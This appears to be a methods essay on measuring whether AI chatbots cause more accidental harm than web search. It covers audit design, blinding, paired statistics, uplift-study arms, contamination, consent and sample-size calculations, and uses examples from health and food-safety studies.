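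Each question should be asked more than once, because a chatbot's answers can vary. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, asking once will miss it 90% of the time, and asking five times will still miss it 59% of the time. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice about privacy, safety and security, put every question to each of 18 models five times and averaged the scores. Averaging is right because five answers to the same question about a turkey are little evidence of how the assistant answers questions about electrical sockets.

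Smollin warns that a conversation can drift from good advice to bad, so follow-up turns matter. The auditor can write follow-ups such as "but it smells fine" in advance. A chatbot may also ask a question, so each case needs a short list of facts that the auditor reveals only on request. For example, the auditor would say that the turkey was out for six hours only if the chatbot asked. For search, the equivalent of a follow-up is a second query.

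Graders should not know which source an answer came from. Draelos and colleagues gave the answers random labels and shuffled their order, and the doctors who graded them had no part in collecting them. By contrast, the graders in *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2026) knew which summaries came from chatbots and which from human information scientists, and one member of each grading pair had written the human summary. Hiding the source is harder when one answer is a conversation and the other is a web page. An auditor can convert both to plain text, remove brand names, and ask the graders to guess the source. If they usually guess correctly, the blinding has failed and the auditor should report that.

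Errors, missing warnings and severity need separate scores. GPT-4's suggestion that evening primrose oil might help eczema was wrong but harmless. Advice on a child's fever can be dangerous if it fails to mention that a feverish baby under three months old needs emergency care, an example from Draelos and colleagues. Their doctors had separate tags for unsafe advice, false or outdated content, missing information, missing questions about the patient's history, and poor writing.

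*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used a language model to rate how likely harm was, how severe it would be, and how adequate the answer's safeguards were, each on a seven-point scale. Such scales are good for ranking answers, but a likelihood of "six out of seven" cannot be used to estimate the number of injuries. It would be better to ask graders how many of 1,000 people who followed the advice would be hurt, and how badly.

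At least two experts should grade each answer. In the audit by Draelos and colleagues, one doctor graded all four chatbots' answers to a given question. A strict doctor would have marked down all four, so the comparison between chatbots is more trustworthy than the overall error rate. The same would be true of a comparison between a chatbot and search if the same doctor graded both.

### What someone learns from a page of links

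Graders can score a chatbot's answer directly, but before they can score a page of search results, somebody has to decide which parts the person would read and what that person would conclude if the pages disagreed.

In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) put 150 yes-or-no health questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and to seven language models. To get an answer from each search engine, they simulated readers. Software found the most relevant passages in each of the top 20 results, and GPT-3 decided whether they answered yes, no or neither. A "lazy" reader believed the first page that gave an answer, and needed between 1.4 and 2 results on average to find one. A "diligent" reader continued until three pages had given answers, usually after four or five results, and went with the majority.

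Between 50% and 70% of the search results gave the correct answer, compared with about 80% for the language models. But most of the failures in search were pages that did not answer the question, whereas the researchers forced the models to say yes or no. Among pages that did answer, 80–90% were right. The simulated readers, who skipped pages without an answer, still made fewer correct decisions than the models, but the models' advantage was much smaller than in the first comparison.

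Diligent readers did no better than lazy ones. If each page were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three would be right 94% of the time. Diligence probably didn't help because the pages tended to be wrong about the same questions. The models struggled with those questions too. Where every model failed, the share of correct results in the search engines' top ten fell from 60% to 4% in one set of 50 questions, and from 50% to 23% in another. Someone who turns from a chatbot to a search engine for a second opinion may therefore find the same mistake.

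Assistants that search the web are likely to make even more of the same errors as search engines. When Fernández-Pichel and colleagues gave the models three passages from Google, the models were rarely wrong if all three passages were correct, but much less accurate if all three were incorrect.

The study is a good template but weak evidence about accidents today. Its newest model dates from August 2024, its search results included no AI summaries, and its simulated readers trusted a hospital and a supplement shop equally. A yes-or-no score can also penalise safe advice. When asked whether bleach can prevent COVID-19, models replied that nobody should swallow it. The researchers counted this as an error because bleach does work on surfaces, but a person at risk of an accident needs that warning.

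An auditor today should simulate at least one more reader, who stops at the AI summary. In an invented example, following the search results would be unsafe on 8% of questions for someone who reads only the summary, 17% for a lazy reader and 14% for a diligent one. If these groups make up 40%, 50% and 10% of people, the average is 13.1%. An assistant that is unsafe on 11% of the questions would then be safer than search on average, but more dangerous than search for people who read only the summary. The auditor should therefore publish the result for each reader as well as the average.

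### A paired comparison

Suppose an audit has 200 questions, and graders judge the assistant's answer and the page that a lazy reader would believe.

| | Search safe | Search unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant safe** | 154 | 24 |
| **Assistant unsafe** | 12 | 10 |

The assistant gives unsafe answers to 22 questions (11%) and search to 34 (17%), a difference of 6 percentage points.

To judge whether this could be luck, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 164 questions on which the sources did equally well or badly. If they were equally safe overall, the other 36 should split about evenly. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

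(24 − 12)² ÷ (24 + 12) = 144 ÷ 36 = 4.0

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.046). This is just under the conventional 5% threshold, but an exact calculation gives 6.5%, so the auditor should choose the method before seeing the data and put little weight on whether the result falls above or below the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 11.8 points. The assistant is probably safer on questions like these, but the advantage could be tiny.

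Asking both sources the same questions makes the audit more sensitive. If the auditor had given each source its own 200 questions and found the same 11% and 17%, p would be about 0.08. Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both sources, as in the study by Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, and the paired test accounts for that shared difficulty.

So far every unsafe answer has counted equally. Suppose that three of the 12 answers on which only the assistant was unsafe could put someone in hospital, while the other nine, and all 24 on which only search was unsafe, could cause an upset stomach at worst. Assume also that the ten shared errors are equally severe in both sources, so they can be left out. If a severe error does five times as much harm as a minor one, the assistant scores 9 + 3 × 5 = 24, the same as search. If it does 20 times as much, the assistant scores 69 against 24.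 Three answers out of 200 would then make the assistant's unshared errors nearly three times as harmful as search's, even though it has half as many of them.

But three answers are weak evidence. If both sources were equally prone to severe errors, all three would come from the same source a quarter of the time. The auditor would need six severe errors from one source and none from the other to bring that probability below 5%. A source that made no severe errors on 200 questions could still make them on up to about 1.5% of questions in general. An audit large enough to compare ordinary mistakes is therefore much too small to compare severe errors, which matter most. The best remedy is to include many more questions on which a severe error is possible, such as those about medicines for infants, and then weight the results by how often people ask each question.

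### Error rates with nothing beside them

Many audits test only chatbots, so they can't show how much harm chatbots add compared with web search. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, doctors judged between 5% and 13% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. These rates are worrying, and they help developers compare their products with others. But the study didn't include search results for the same questions, which would have been easy to add because people commonly type those questions into search engines.

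A more widely reported test has the same gap. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a study of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. For the study, published in *Nature Medicine* that February, researchers wrote 60 medical scenarios and produced 960 conversations by varying details such as the patient's sex or whether a friend played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In one asthma case, it recognised early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. It also recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

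The study compared ChatGPT Health with doctors, but few people with worsening asthma have a doctor at hand. A useful baseline would be what patients decide with a search engine or by themselves. Laypeople missed a smaller share of emergencies in the RepVig research described earlier, but that research used different cases, so the comparison doesn't establish that ChatGPT Health is worse than no advice. The choice of cases can change the result greatly. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review comparing these tools with unaided people, found that the accuracy of symptom-checking apps ranged from about 12% to about 90%.

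The 52% figure is also uncertain. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it comes from 33 errors in 64 conversations, which were all variations on four scenarios. Two were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Because the 16 versions of each scenario are not independent, the figure is much less certain than 64 conversations would suggest.

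Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave one version of each of these four scenarios to six other models. The original test had required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. In that format, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. But every free answer counted as an error had recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours" rather than "emergency department now". The format had the opposite effect in a separate experiment with another asthma case, where GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers but in only four of 25 when it had to choose a letter.

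This shows that the format of an audit can change an error rate by more than the likely difference between a chatbot and a search engine. An audit should therefore give both the same task, which has to be ordinary written advice because a search engine cannot choose from lettered options. The result does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, since the researchers could not test it.

Studying real conversations avoids some of these problems. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Their automated judge rated between 21% and 26% of these as high-risk, depending on the country. For people whose earlier conversations mentioned a relevant detail, such as an ulcer or past surgery, the judge rescored the answers with that information. This raised the high-risk share by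 13 to 17 percentage points. Fitness advice, which had looked fairly safe, became one of the highest-risk categories.

An exercise page on the web would be just as unsuitable as a chatbot's answer for someone recovering from surgery, and the page's author knows nothing about the reader. So not all of the extra risk found by considering the person's history is marginal harm. An auditor should write a short medical history for each question and grade both sources against it. The chatbot may well do better than the web page if it uses what it knows about the person.

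In *SafeText*, which is now mainly of historical interest, Levy, Allaway and colleagues (2022) took 367 everyday situations from Reddit forums that post bad advice as a joke, and had language models complete sentences about them. Only 0.5% of GPT-3's completions were unsafe. In 2024, the lowest rate in the study by Draelos and colleagues was 5%. This difference doesn't show that chatbots became ten times more dangerous, because the two studies used different standards. In *SafeText*, four out of five online workers had to agree that a short phrase could cause physical harm, while in the later study one doctor needed to find only one dangerous element in a long answer to a medical question.

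### What the comparisons have found

Chatbots mostly do better than search engines in studies that test both. Trillo Domínguez, Martín Neira and Olvera Lobo (2026), in *Dr. Google vs. Dr. ChatGPT in Online Health Self-Consultation*, reviewed 63 studies from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that ChatGPT was consistently more accurate than Google and gave better information. There are exceptions, such as *Use of Generative AI for Improving Health Literacy in Reproductive Health*, which found that an early version of ChatGPT was less accurate and less up to date than Google.

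The review gives less support to a claim about injuries. One of its main measures is DISCERN, which *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions* (Whittaker and Sun, 2025) describes as an instrument for assessing written material. Quality scores of this kind are only an indirect guide to injuries. Only about 40% of ChatGPT's answers in the reviewed studies gave guidance that people could clearly act on, and between 31% and 45% of its references contained fabrications. False references make bad advice harder to catch, because a careful person who tries to check it has no real source to consult.

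Research on first aid is closer to the subject of accidents. *Generative artificial intelligence as a source of advice on resuscitation* (Birkun, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of AI advice for untrained people. Seventeen found flaws. Eleven reported incomplete instructions, eleven reported inaccurate ones, and seven reported superfluous guidance that was irrelevant or possibly harmful. These counts don't show how often answers were flawed, because a study that grades enough answers will nearly always find a flaw. Birkun also led four of the 19 studies. Google's short answers to Birkun and Gautam's first-aid queries were poor too, so the obvious next step is to put those queries to both chatbots and Google and grade the answers in the same way.

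The web search that chatbots are compared with has since come to include Google's AI Overviews. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. They found medical safeguards in 11% of Overviews and 7% of featured snippets, the older type of answer that Google copies from a web page. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time, so a parent's risk could depend on which one they read.

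In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench into Google for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). HealthBench is OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, each with scoring criteria from doctors. AI Overviews appeared for 96% of the questions and earned 54% of the available points for accuracy, but only 22% for completeness. Where doctors had anticipated a particular false or dangerous claim, 22% of Overviews made that claim. The true rate of dangerous claims may be higher because, as Draelos and colleagues note, HealthBench penalises only those that doctors thought of in advance.

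But Agnoli and colleagues compared Overviews with ordinary search results only on the credibility of the sources, and did not grade the search results against the doctors' criteria. Judged by signs such as named authors and disclosed funding, the pages cited by Overviews did worse than the top five results on four of six credibility criteria. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which was not limited to health, found instead that the sites cited by Overviews were more credible than the others on the first page. Settling this disagreement would reveal little about safety, because an Overview can give advice that does not appear in its sources. One Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the pages it cited said so.

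An auditor could fill this gap fairly cheaply by putting the HealthBench questions to a chatbot, collecting the AI Overview and the pages that lazy and diligent readers would believe, and grading everything against the same criteria. Most of the questions are about illness, not accidents, so they would need some filtering. They are also public, so developers may have trained their models on them, and it would be wise to add some new ones.

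The systems in these studies vary widely in age:

| Study | Systems tested | When | Search tested on the same questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | GPT-2, GPT-3 | 2022 | No |
| Fernández-Pichel and colleagues | GPT-3 to GPT-4, Flan-T5, Llama 3.1 | Models from 2024 or earlier | Yes |
| Draelos and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 | Late 2024 | No |
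| Blasingame and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3, Copilot | January–April 2025 | No |
| Jindal and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | No |
| Mount Sinai | ChatGPT Health | Early 2026 | No |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 to 5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and 3.1 | Early 2026 | No |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 | December 2022–February 2026 | No |
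| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews | September 2026 | Only for credibility of sources |

The leading assistants of December 2026 are newer than every chatbot in the table, and are probably safer on most tests of medical knowledge. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk conversations rose with each major ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 in only two. Part of the rise may come from their scoring method, which gives each conversation the score of its worst message. If newer models hold longer conversations, each conversation has more chances to receive a bad score, even if no single answer is more dangerous than before. An auditor can check this by putting the same private set of questions, with a fixed number of turns, to each new model and to the search engine on the same day.

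## Designing an experiment that gives some people a chatbot and others a search engine

An audit can show that a chatbot gives safer advice about leftovers than a search engine does, but not that fewer of its users eat spoiled leftovers. To find that out, researchers have to give the chatbot to some people and the search engine to others, and watch what they do. AI researchers call this an uplift study, meaning an experiment that measures how access to AI changes what people do or achieve, compared with a group without it. The name is misleading because some of these studies find no improvement, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

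The researchers randomly assign each person a chatbot or a search engine. With enough people, each group will contain about the same share of careless cooks, so the tool is the only likely explanation for a large difference in what the groups do.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such experiments. They are based on transparency and on four kinds of validity that social scientists have long used to judge experiments.

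| Kind of validity | Question | How a study of leftovers could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the measure capture what it should? | It tests what people know about bacteria, not what they would eat |
| Internal | Did the tool cause the difference? | People in the search group use a chatbot on their phones |
| External | To whom and to what does the result apply? | All the participants are students, and they all use one version of one chatbot |
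| Statistical conclusion | Is the evidence strong and precise enough for the claim? | There are 50 people in each group, so chance could hide a large effect |

Strength in one row does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a perfectly randomised test of what people know about bacteria can reliably measure how chatbots affect that knowledge without showing whether they lead to more accidental self-injury than web search does.

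### Success and error

Much of the experience with uplift studies comes from research on misuse. In mid-2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed were at least partly about whether AI could help an attacker.

Researchers who study accidents test whether participants make mistakes at ordinary tasks, while those who study misuse test whether participants succeed at difficult ones. An assistant that makes people more capable lowers the risk of accidents but raises the risk of misuse.

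Misuse researchers often want to know the worst that could happen, so it makes sense for them to train participants, reward success and switch off the model's safeguards. A study of accidents should focus more on ordinary use, so participants should get no training and should use the product as the public gets it, with its warnings and refusals. Researchers should also be careful with rewards, because *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that incentives can change performance dramatically. Someone who earns $20 for each safe decision will probably check more carefully than someone who is hungry at home.

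Suitable participants are much easier to recruit for studies of accidents than for studies of misuse. Misuse studies use students or professionals as stand-ins because nobody can recruit real attackers, whereas a study of accidental food poisoning can easily find people who have leftovers in the kitchen.

### People, hazards and groups

Participants should be people who could plausibly face the hazard, such as parents for a study of children's medicines. Their experience with AI also matters. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably gain little from AI, but might do much better after six months of learning about it. Introductory training for everyone, which some interviewees suggested, would be a mistake in an accident study because it could remove the errors being studied, such as forgetting to tell the chatbot that the turkey sat out for six hours.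 It is better to measure people's AI experience and knowledge of the hazard beforehand, then randomise separately among the experienced and the inexperienced, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends.

Researchers should choose hazards that some people handle well and others handle badly. If nearly everyone already makes the safe choice, even excellent advice will make no visible difference. As in an audit, each hazard also needs a similar but harmless case, so that participants who throw everything away do not get a perfect score. Researchers should not pick only the questions that the assistant got wrong in an audit, since this would guarantee a bad result for the assistant. They also should not assume that a result for one hazard applies to others.

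Next come the groups, which researchers also call arms. A full study would have five:

| Group | What participants may use | What comparing it with the assistant group shows |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | A chatbot, as the public gets it | – |
| Search without AI summaries | A search engine with the AI summaries removed | How the assistant compares with search before AI |
| Search as it now is | The same search engine, unaltered | What would change if the assistant refused and its users searched instead |
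| Label only | The packaging or leaflet | What the assistant adds for people who would have read no further |
| Own choice | Anything except a chatbot, or nothing | Marginal harm across all the sources that people really choose |

The own-choice group is especially useful because it shows whether people search, read the label or guess, without relying on surveys of where they would have gone. Participants may look things up more often than they would at home because they know they are being studied, so the share who guess will probably be too low.

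Researchers must also decide whether the chatbot group may use a search engine. Taking search away gives a cleaner comparison between the two tools. If search is allowed, researchers can measure the effect of having a chatbot available, which is how marginal harm is defined here, and account for people who check what the chatbot tells them.

Researchers can use a browser extension to separate ordinary web search from search with AI answers. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) built one that deleted Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. They randomly assigned 1,065 Americans to search without Overviews, to search as usual, or to use Google's conversational AI Mode, for two weeks in early 2026. Over 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure. Their behavior still differed. According to the researchers'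 later account in ProMarket, an Overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% when it appeared.

AI Mode was much less popular. More people in that group removed the extension, and some installed other software to get around it. The people who stayed were no longer a random sample, so Agarwal and Sen treated their results as exploratory. An accident study that forces people to use a chatbot for weeks could have the same problem.

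An experiment measuring the marginal harm from accidents should let the chatbot and the search engine keep their different interfaces, because a chatbot may cause or prevent accidents by holding a conversation. *Principles and Guidelines* instead recommends giving every group the same interface and disabling the AI features for those who go without, which helps isolate what the model itself contributes.

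The last choice is whether to assign each person to one tool or give everyone both tools and randomise which one they use for each question. Randomising questions requires fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. But a participant who learns the two-hour rule from the chatbot will remember it when the next question comes with a search engine, which makes search look safer than it is. For accidents, it is usually better to randomise people, or whole households if their members are likely to talk about the study.

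### What counts as an unsafe act

Experts should write down which acts are unsafe before anyone takes part, because small differences in the definition can change the result greatly. *Liquid medication errors and dosing tools* (Yin, Parker and Sanders, 2016) reports an experiment in which about 84% of parents made at least one error measuring liquid medicine for children, but only 21% measured out more than double the dose. If a researcher counted every error, the rate would already be so high that a bad chatbot could raise it only a little.

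*Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children*, a trial with the caregivers of children leaving hospital, used the percentage by which a measured dose differed from the prescribed one as its main outcome, instead of a cutoff for errors, because no standard, clinically meaningful definition of a dosing error exists. This keeps more information, but an average can hide the few errors that matter. A chatbot that leads one parent in fifty to make a tenfold error is far more dangerous than one that leads every parent to be slightly inaccurate, whatever the averages are. It would be better to record the exact dose and also have toxicologists set a danger threshold for each medicine in advance.

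Before collecting data, researchers should publish a plan that names one main outcome, such as the share of people who make an unsafe choice. Otherwise they could test many outcomes and report whichever looks most interesting. They should also record excessive caution as a separate outcome.

Researchers cannot hide from participants whether they are using a chatbot, so some of the results will reflect what people expect of AI. Paskov and colleagues say that whether to remove this effect depends on the research question. An accident study should keep it, because misplaced trust is one way people get hurt. But the experts who judge participants' choices need not know who used which tool, because researchers can show them an answer such as "I would reheat it and eat it" without the conversation that led to it.

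### Testing dangerous choices without danger

The cheapest method is a written scenario. Participants read that a turkey has been on the table since lunch, use their assigned tool, and write what they would do next. They should answer in their own words, since a list of options could alert them to a danger they had missed. Thousands of people can do this online within days. However, people who write that they would throw the turkey away might still eat it at home.

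Watching people cook in a staged kitchen gets closer to real behaviour. The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) hired the research institute RTI International and North Carolina State University to do this. FSIS's *Breakfast Study Report Executive Summary* describes five rounds of experiments, each examining one behaviour and testing a way to change it. In one round, the researchers sent half the participants messages and videos advising them not to wash raw poultry. Everyone then cooked chicken thighs and made a salad, and the researchers checked whether bacteria had reached the salad. Nearly 60% of those who washed their poultry had bacteria in the sink afterwards, according to RTI International.

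In the final round, the researchers injected pork sausage with harmless bacteria that they could trace around the kitchen. Quality Assurance & Food Safety reported that 34% of participants contaminated the sink and 26% contaminated the cantaloupe. With harmful bacteria, the same mistakes could have caused food poisoning.

An accident study could copy this design almost exactly, giving half the participants a chatbot and the other half a search engine instead of the videos. The same idea works at a workbench. A socket that isn't connected to the mains can light a lamp when a participant touches a part that would normally be live, and bottles with the labels of real cleaning products can contain coloured water.

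Where no harmless substitute exists, researchers can stop people just before the dangerous step. In the trial with children leaving hospital, caregivers filled a syringe with a dose and sent in a photograph, and the researchers read the amount from it. A laboratory version could use coloured water and involve no child. For the turkey, a participant could put the food on a plate or in the bin, and a researcher would take the plate away before anyone eats from it.

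Written scenarios and a staged kitchen work best together, because the scenarios can cover many hazards and people, while the kitchen can test whether written answers predict behaviour. If 10% of people write that they would eat the turkey but 25% put it on a plate, the written results need correcting. If this gap is larger among chatbot users than among search users, written scenarios alone would misstate the difference between the two groups.

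### Consent and debriefing

Randomly giving people a source that might mislead them is easier to justify when nobody knows which source is safer and the experiment contains no real hazard. Participants still need to know that they might use AI and that the researchers will record what they type, which could include health details. *Principles and Guidelines* also calls for checks that participants understand what they are agreeing to.

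People who know that a study is about food poisoning will be on their guard, which can spoil the results, so researchers may prefer to say that they are studying everyday decisions. They may also have to tell participants that turkey has been out since lunch when it is actually fresh. *Principles and Guidelines* allows deception if an ethics board approves it and the researchers explain it to participants afterwards.

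In an accident study, this explanation, or debriefing, is also a safety measure. Somebody who learned from a chatbot that reheating makes old turkey safe will take that belief home. Somebody who mixed two bottles of coloured water and saw nothing happen will go home believing that the products they stood for are safe to mix. Participants in every group should therefore get the correct answer to every scenario and answer a short question to show that they have understood it. Dangerous false beliefs should be corrected before the person leaves, even though waiting until the study is over would stop participants from passing the answers on. Scheduling participants who know each other together is a safer way to prevent leaks.

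The guidelines also suggest offering AI access to the group that went without, for fairness. This makes sense when AI is likely to benefit people. In a study of whether chatbot use leads to injuries, it would be better to give that group a page of correct safety advice.

Any study that lets people ask about their own lives needs stronger protection. If a participant mentions that a child has just swallowed something, a researcher who reads the log a week later will be too late to help. Staff would have to monitor conversations live, or at least display the poison line's number throughout, even though either measure would make the study slightly safer than real life. They should also set rules in advance for stopping the study if one group is getting hurt.

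### Contamination and changing models

People in the search group may use a chatbot anyway. This contamination is harder to prevent than in a drug trial, where participants usually can't get the drug themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists several ways it can happen: search engines show AI summaries, web pages contain AI-written text, participants can use a chatbot after hours, and people who know each other may share what they have learned. Deleting the AI Overviews prevents only the first of these.

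Contamination, where people use the tool assigned to the other group, makes the groups more alike. Suppose 10% of people make an unsafe choice with search and 15% do with the chatbot. If a fifth of the search group secretly use the chatbot and make unsafe choices at the same rate as its other users, the search group's rate rises to 11% and the measured difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 4.

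Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried hard to keep the control group from using AI in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, an eight-week laboratory study of 153 novices. The researchers gave the 76 people in the control group Chromebooks with internet access. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked all known AI tools, including the summaries in search results. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and could not use email or messaging apps. Even so, four of the 76 later reported using AI occasionally for the study, and others may not have admitted it.

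An accident study should copy the firewalls but not the ban on contacting people. Many people would ask their mother about the turkey, so a control group that can't do this will make more mistakes than people without a chatbot make in real life.

The people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also suggested separating the groups, monitoring their devices, and offering an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without losing money. Agarwal and Sen similarly asked about compliance only after paying everyone. Paying for good performance makes participants try harder, but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. For written scenarios, a short supervised session with no prize for correct answers probably prevents most cheating.

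Dropping the people who cheated could bias the comparison, because they may differ from the others. They could be the most anxious participants, or the ones who found the search results most confusing. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone according to the group they were assigned to. A second analysis can then estimate the effect of using the assistant. In the example above, everyone in the assistant group used it and 20% of the search group did, a gap of 80 percentage points. Dividing the 4-point difference by 0.8 gives the original 5. This works only if group assignment affects people's choices solely through whether they use the assistant.

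The assistant may also change during the study. One interviewee had seen the same model begin to refuse more requests after an update. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends pinning the model, which means using one fixed version throughout. The drawback for studying accidents is that the fixed versions companies offer to programmers may lack the instructions, web search and memory of the app people have on their phones, and those could affect safety as much as the model does. A good compromise is to test the real app, run all the groups at the same time, finish within a few days and save every answer. Search engines change as well, so researchers should also save the results pages.

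### How many people it takes

Suppose again that 10% of people make an unsafe choice with search and 15% with the assistant. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value of a depends on how strict the researchers are about false alarms, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% threshold. The value of b depends on power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power. This gives

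n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

so a study with two groups needs about 1,360 people. All five groups would need 3,400.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because the field is young and early false alarms could set bad precedents. This raises a to 2.81 and the number of people to about 1,160 per group. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with over 1,000 people per group, so a preregistered study of this size may qualify for the looser threshold.

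The stricter threshold also makes a study more likely to miss a real danger. With 680 people per group, a study using 0.005 would miss a real rise from 10% to 15% about half the time. A false alarm might lead a developer to add an unnecessary warning, while a missed danger could leave many people ill. It seems reasonable to require 0.005 before announcing that an assistant causes unsafe choices, but to investigate its answers on weaker evidence.

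Most uplift studies are much too small for this purpose. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. With 55 in each group, researchers would detect a rise in unsafe choices from 10% to 15% only about one time in eight. The guidelines' rule of thumb, when researchers have no better information, is to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which requires at most about 300 people per group at the 0.005 threshold. That is also too few here, because a rise from 10% to 15% is only about 0.15 standard deviations, even though it means 50% more unsafe choices.

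Giving each person several scenarios reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of scenarios, because someone who is careless in one scenario tends to be careless in others. If the correlation between one person's choices is 0.1, six scenarios provide about as much information as four independent ones, so each group would need 170 people instead of 680. Even hundreds of scenarios per person would provide less information than ten independent ones. Testing whether the effect differs between, for example, older and younger people takes about four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect.

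*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a trial of a protocol on volunteers, concludes that uplift studies should not seek statistical power or formal tests. It recommends a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour instead, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. This is good advice for a pilot study. Watching twenty people ask a chatbot about leftovers could reveal that they never mention how old the food is, which a count of unsafe choices would not show. But measuring marginal harm requires estimating the difference in outcomes between the chatbot and search groups, and twenty people are too few for that.

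### When the study finds no difference

In a hypothetical study with 100 people in each group, 10 make an unsafe choice with search and 15 with the assistant. The difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.3), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 percentage points fewer unsafe choices with the assistant to 14 more. The study is therefore compatible with an assistant that more than doubles the risk. A company might still announce that its assistant is as safe as search, which the study does not show.

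To support a claim of safety, researchers need a non-inferiority test. Before the experiment, they set a margin, which is the most the assistant could increase unsafe choices without the increase mattering. They then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below that margin. Suppose that, with 1,600 people in each group, 160 make an unsafe choice with search and 168 with the assistant. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 2.6. The assistant passes with a margin of 3 points but fails with a margin of 2.

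Choosing the margin is therefore the most important decision, and researchers should base it on injuries. In the invented figures for leftovers, 200 people per 100,000 fell ill without the assistant. If 10% of the 100,000 made an unsafe choice, then one unsafe choice in 50 led to illness. The next table uses that ratio and assumes that the assistant is exactly as safe as search, that each person makes one choice, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of passing.

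| Margin, in percentage points | People needed per group | Extra illnesses per 100,000 at the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 570 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,570 | 60 |
| 1 | 14,100 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 56,500 | 10 |

The hypothetical assistant caused 10 extra illnesses per 100,000 people. Ruling out an effect of that size would take more than 110,000 participants, even when the experiment counts unsafe choices, which are far more common than injuries. An affordable experiment can rule out a large increase in illness, but it can't show that an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people makes nobody ill.

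Poor execution makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because the groups look more alike when participants use the other group's tool, find the scenarios confusing, or get bored and click at random. Intention-to-treat analysis is cautious when researchers are looking for a difference, but it doesn't protect against this problem, so they should also report the estimate for people who used the tool they were given. They can also add a group that receives a correct leaflet written by experts. If that group chooses no more safely than the search group, the experiment probably could not have detected a difference between the chatbot and search either.

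Developers should also test every new model against the same fixed baseline, because small increases that each pass the test can add up.

### Acts that assigned tasks miss

In all these experiments, the researcher supplies the hazard, such as a turkey to prepare. The experiments can therefore show whether the assistant changes how people handle that hazard, but not whether it gives them risky ideas they would never have had otherwise, such as replacing salt with bromide.

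Access to AI changes what people attempt, as METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in an experiment with 57 software developers. The developers proposed their own tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Some said they took on different kinds of task when they had AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without it. Other developers declined to take part at all. METR concluded that its estimate of how much AI speeds up work was probably too low, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing.

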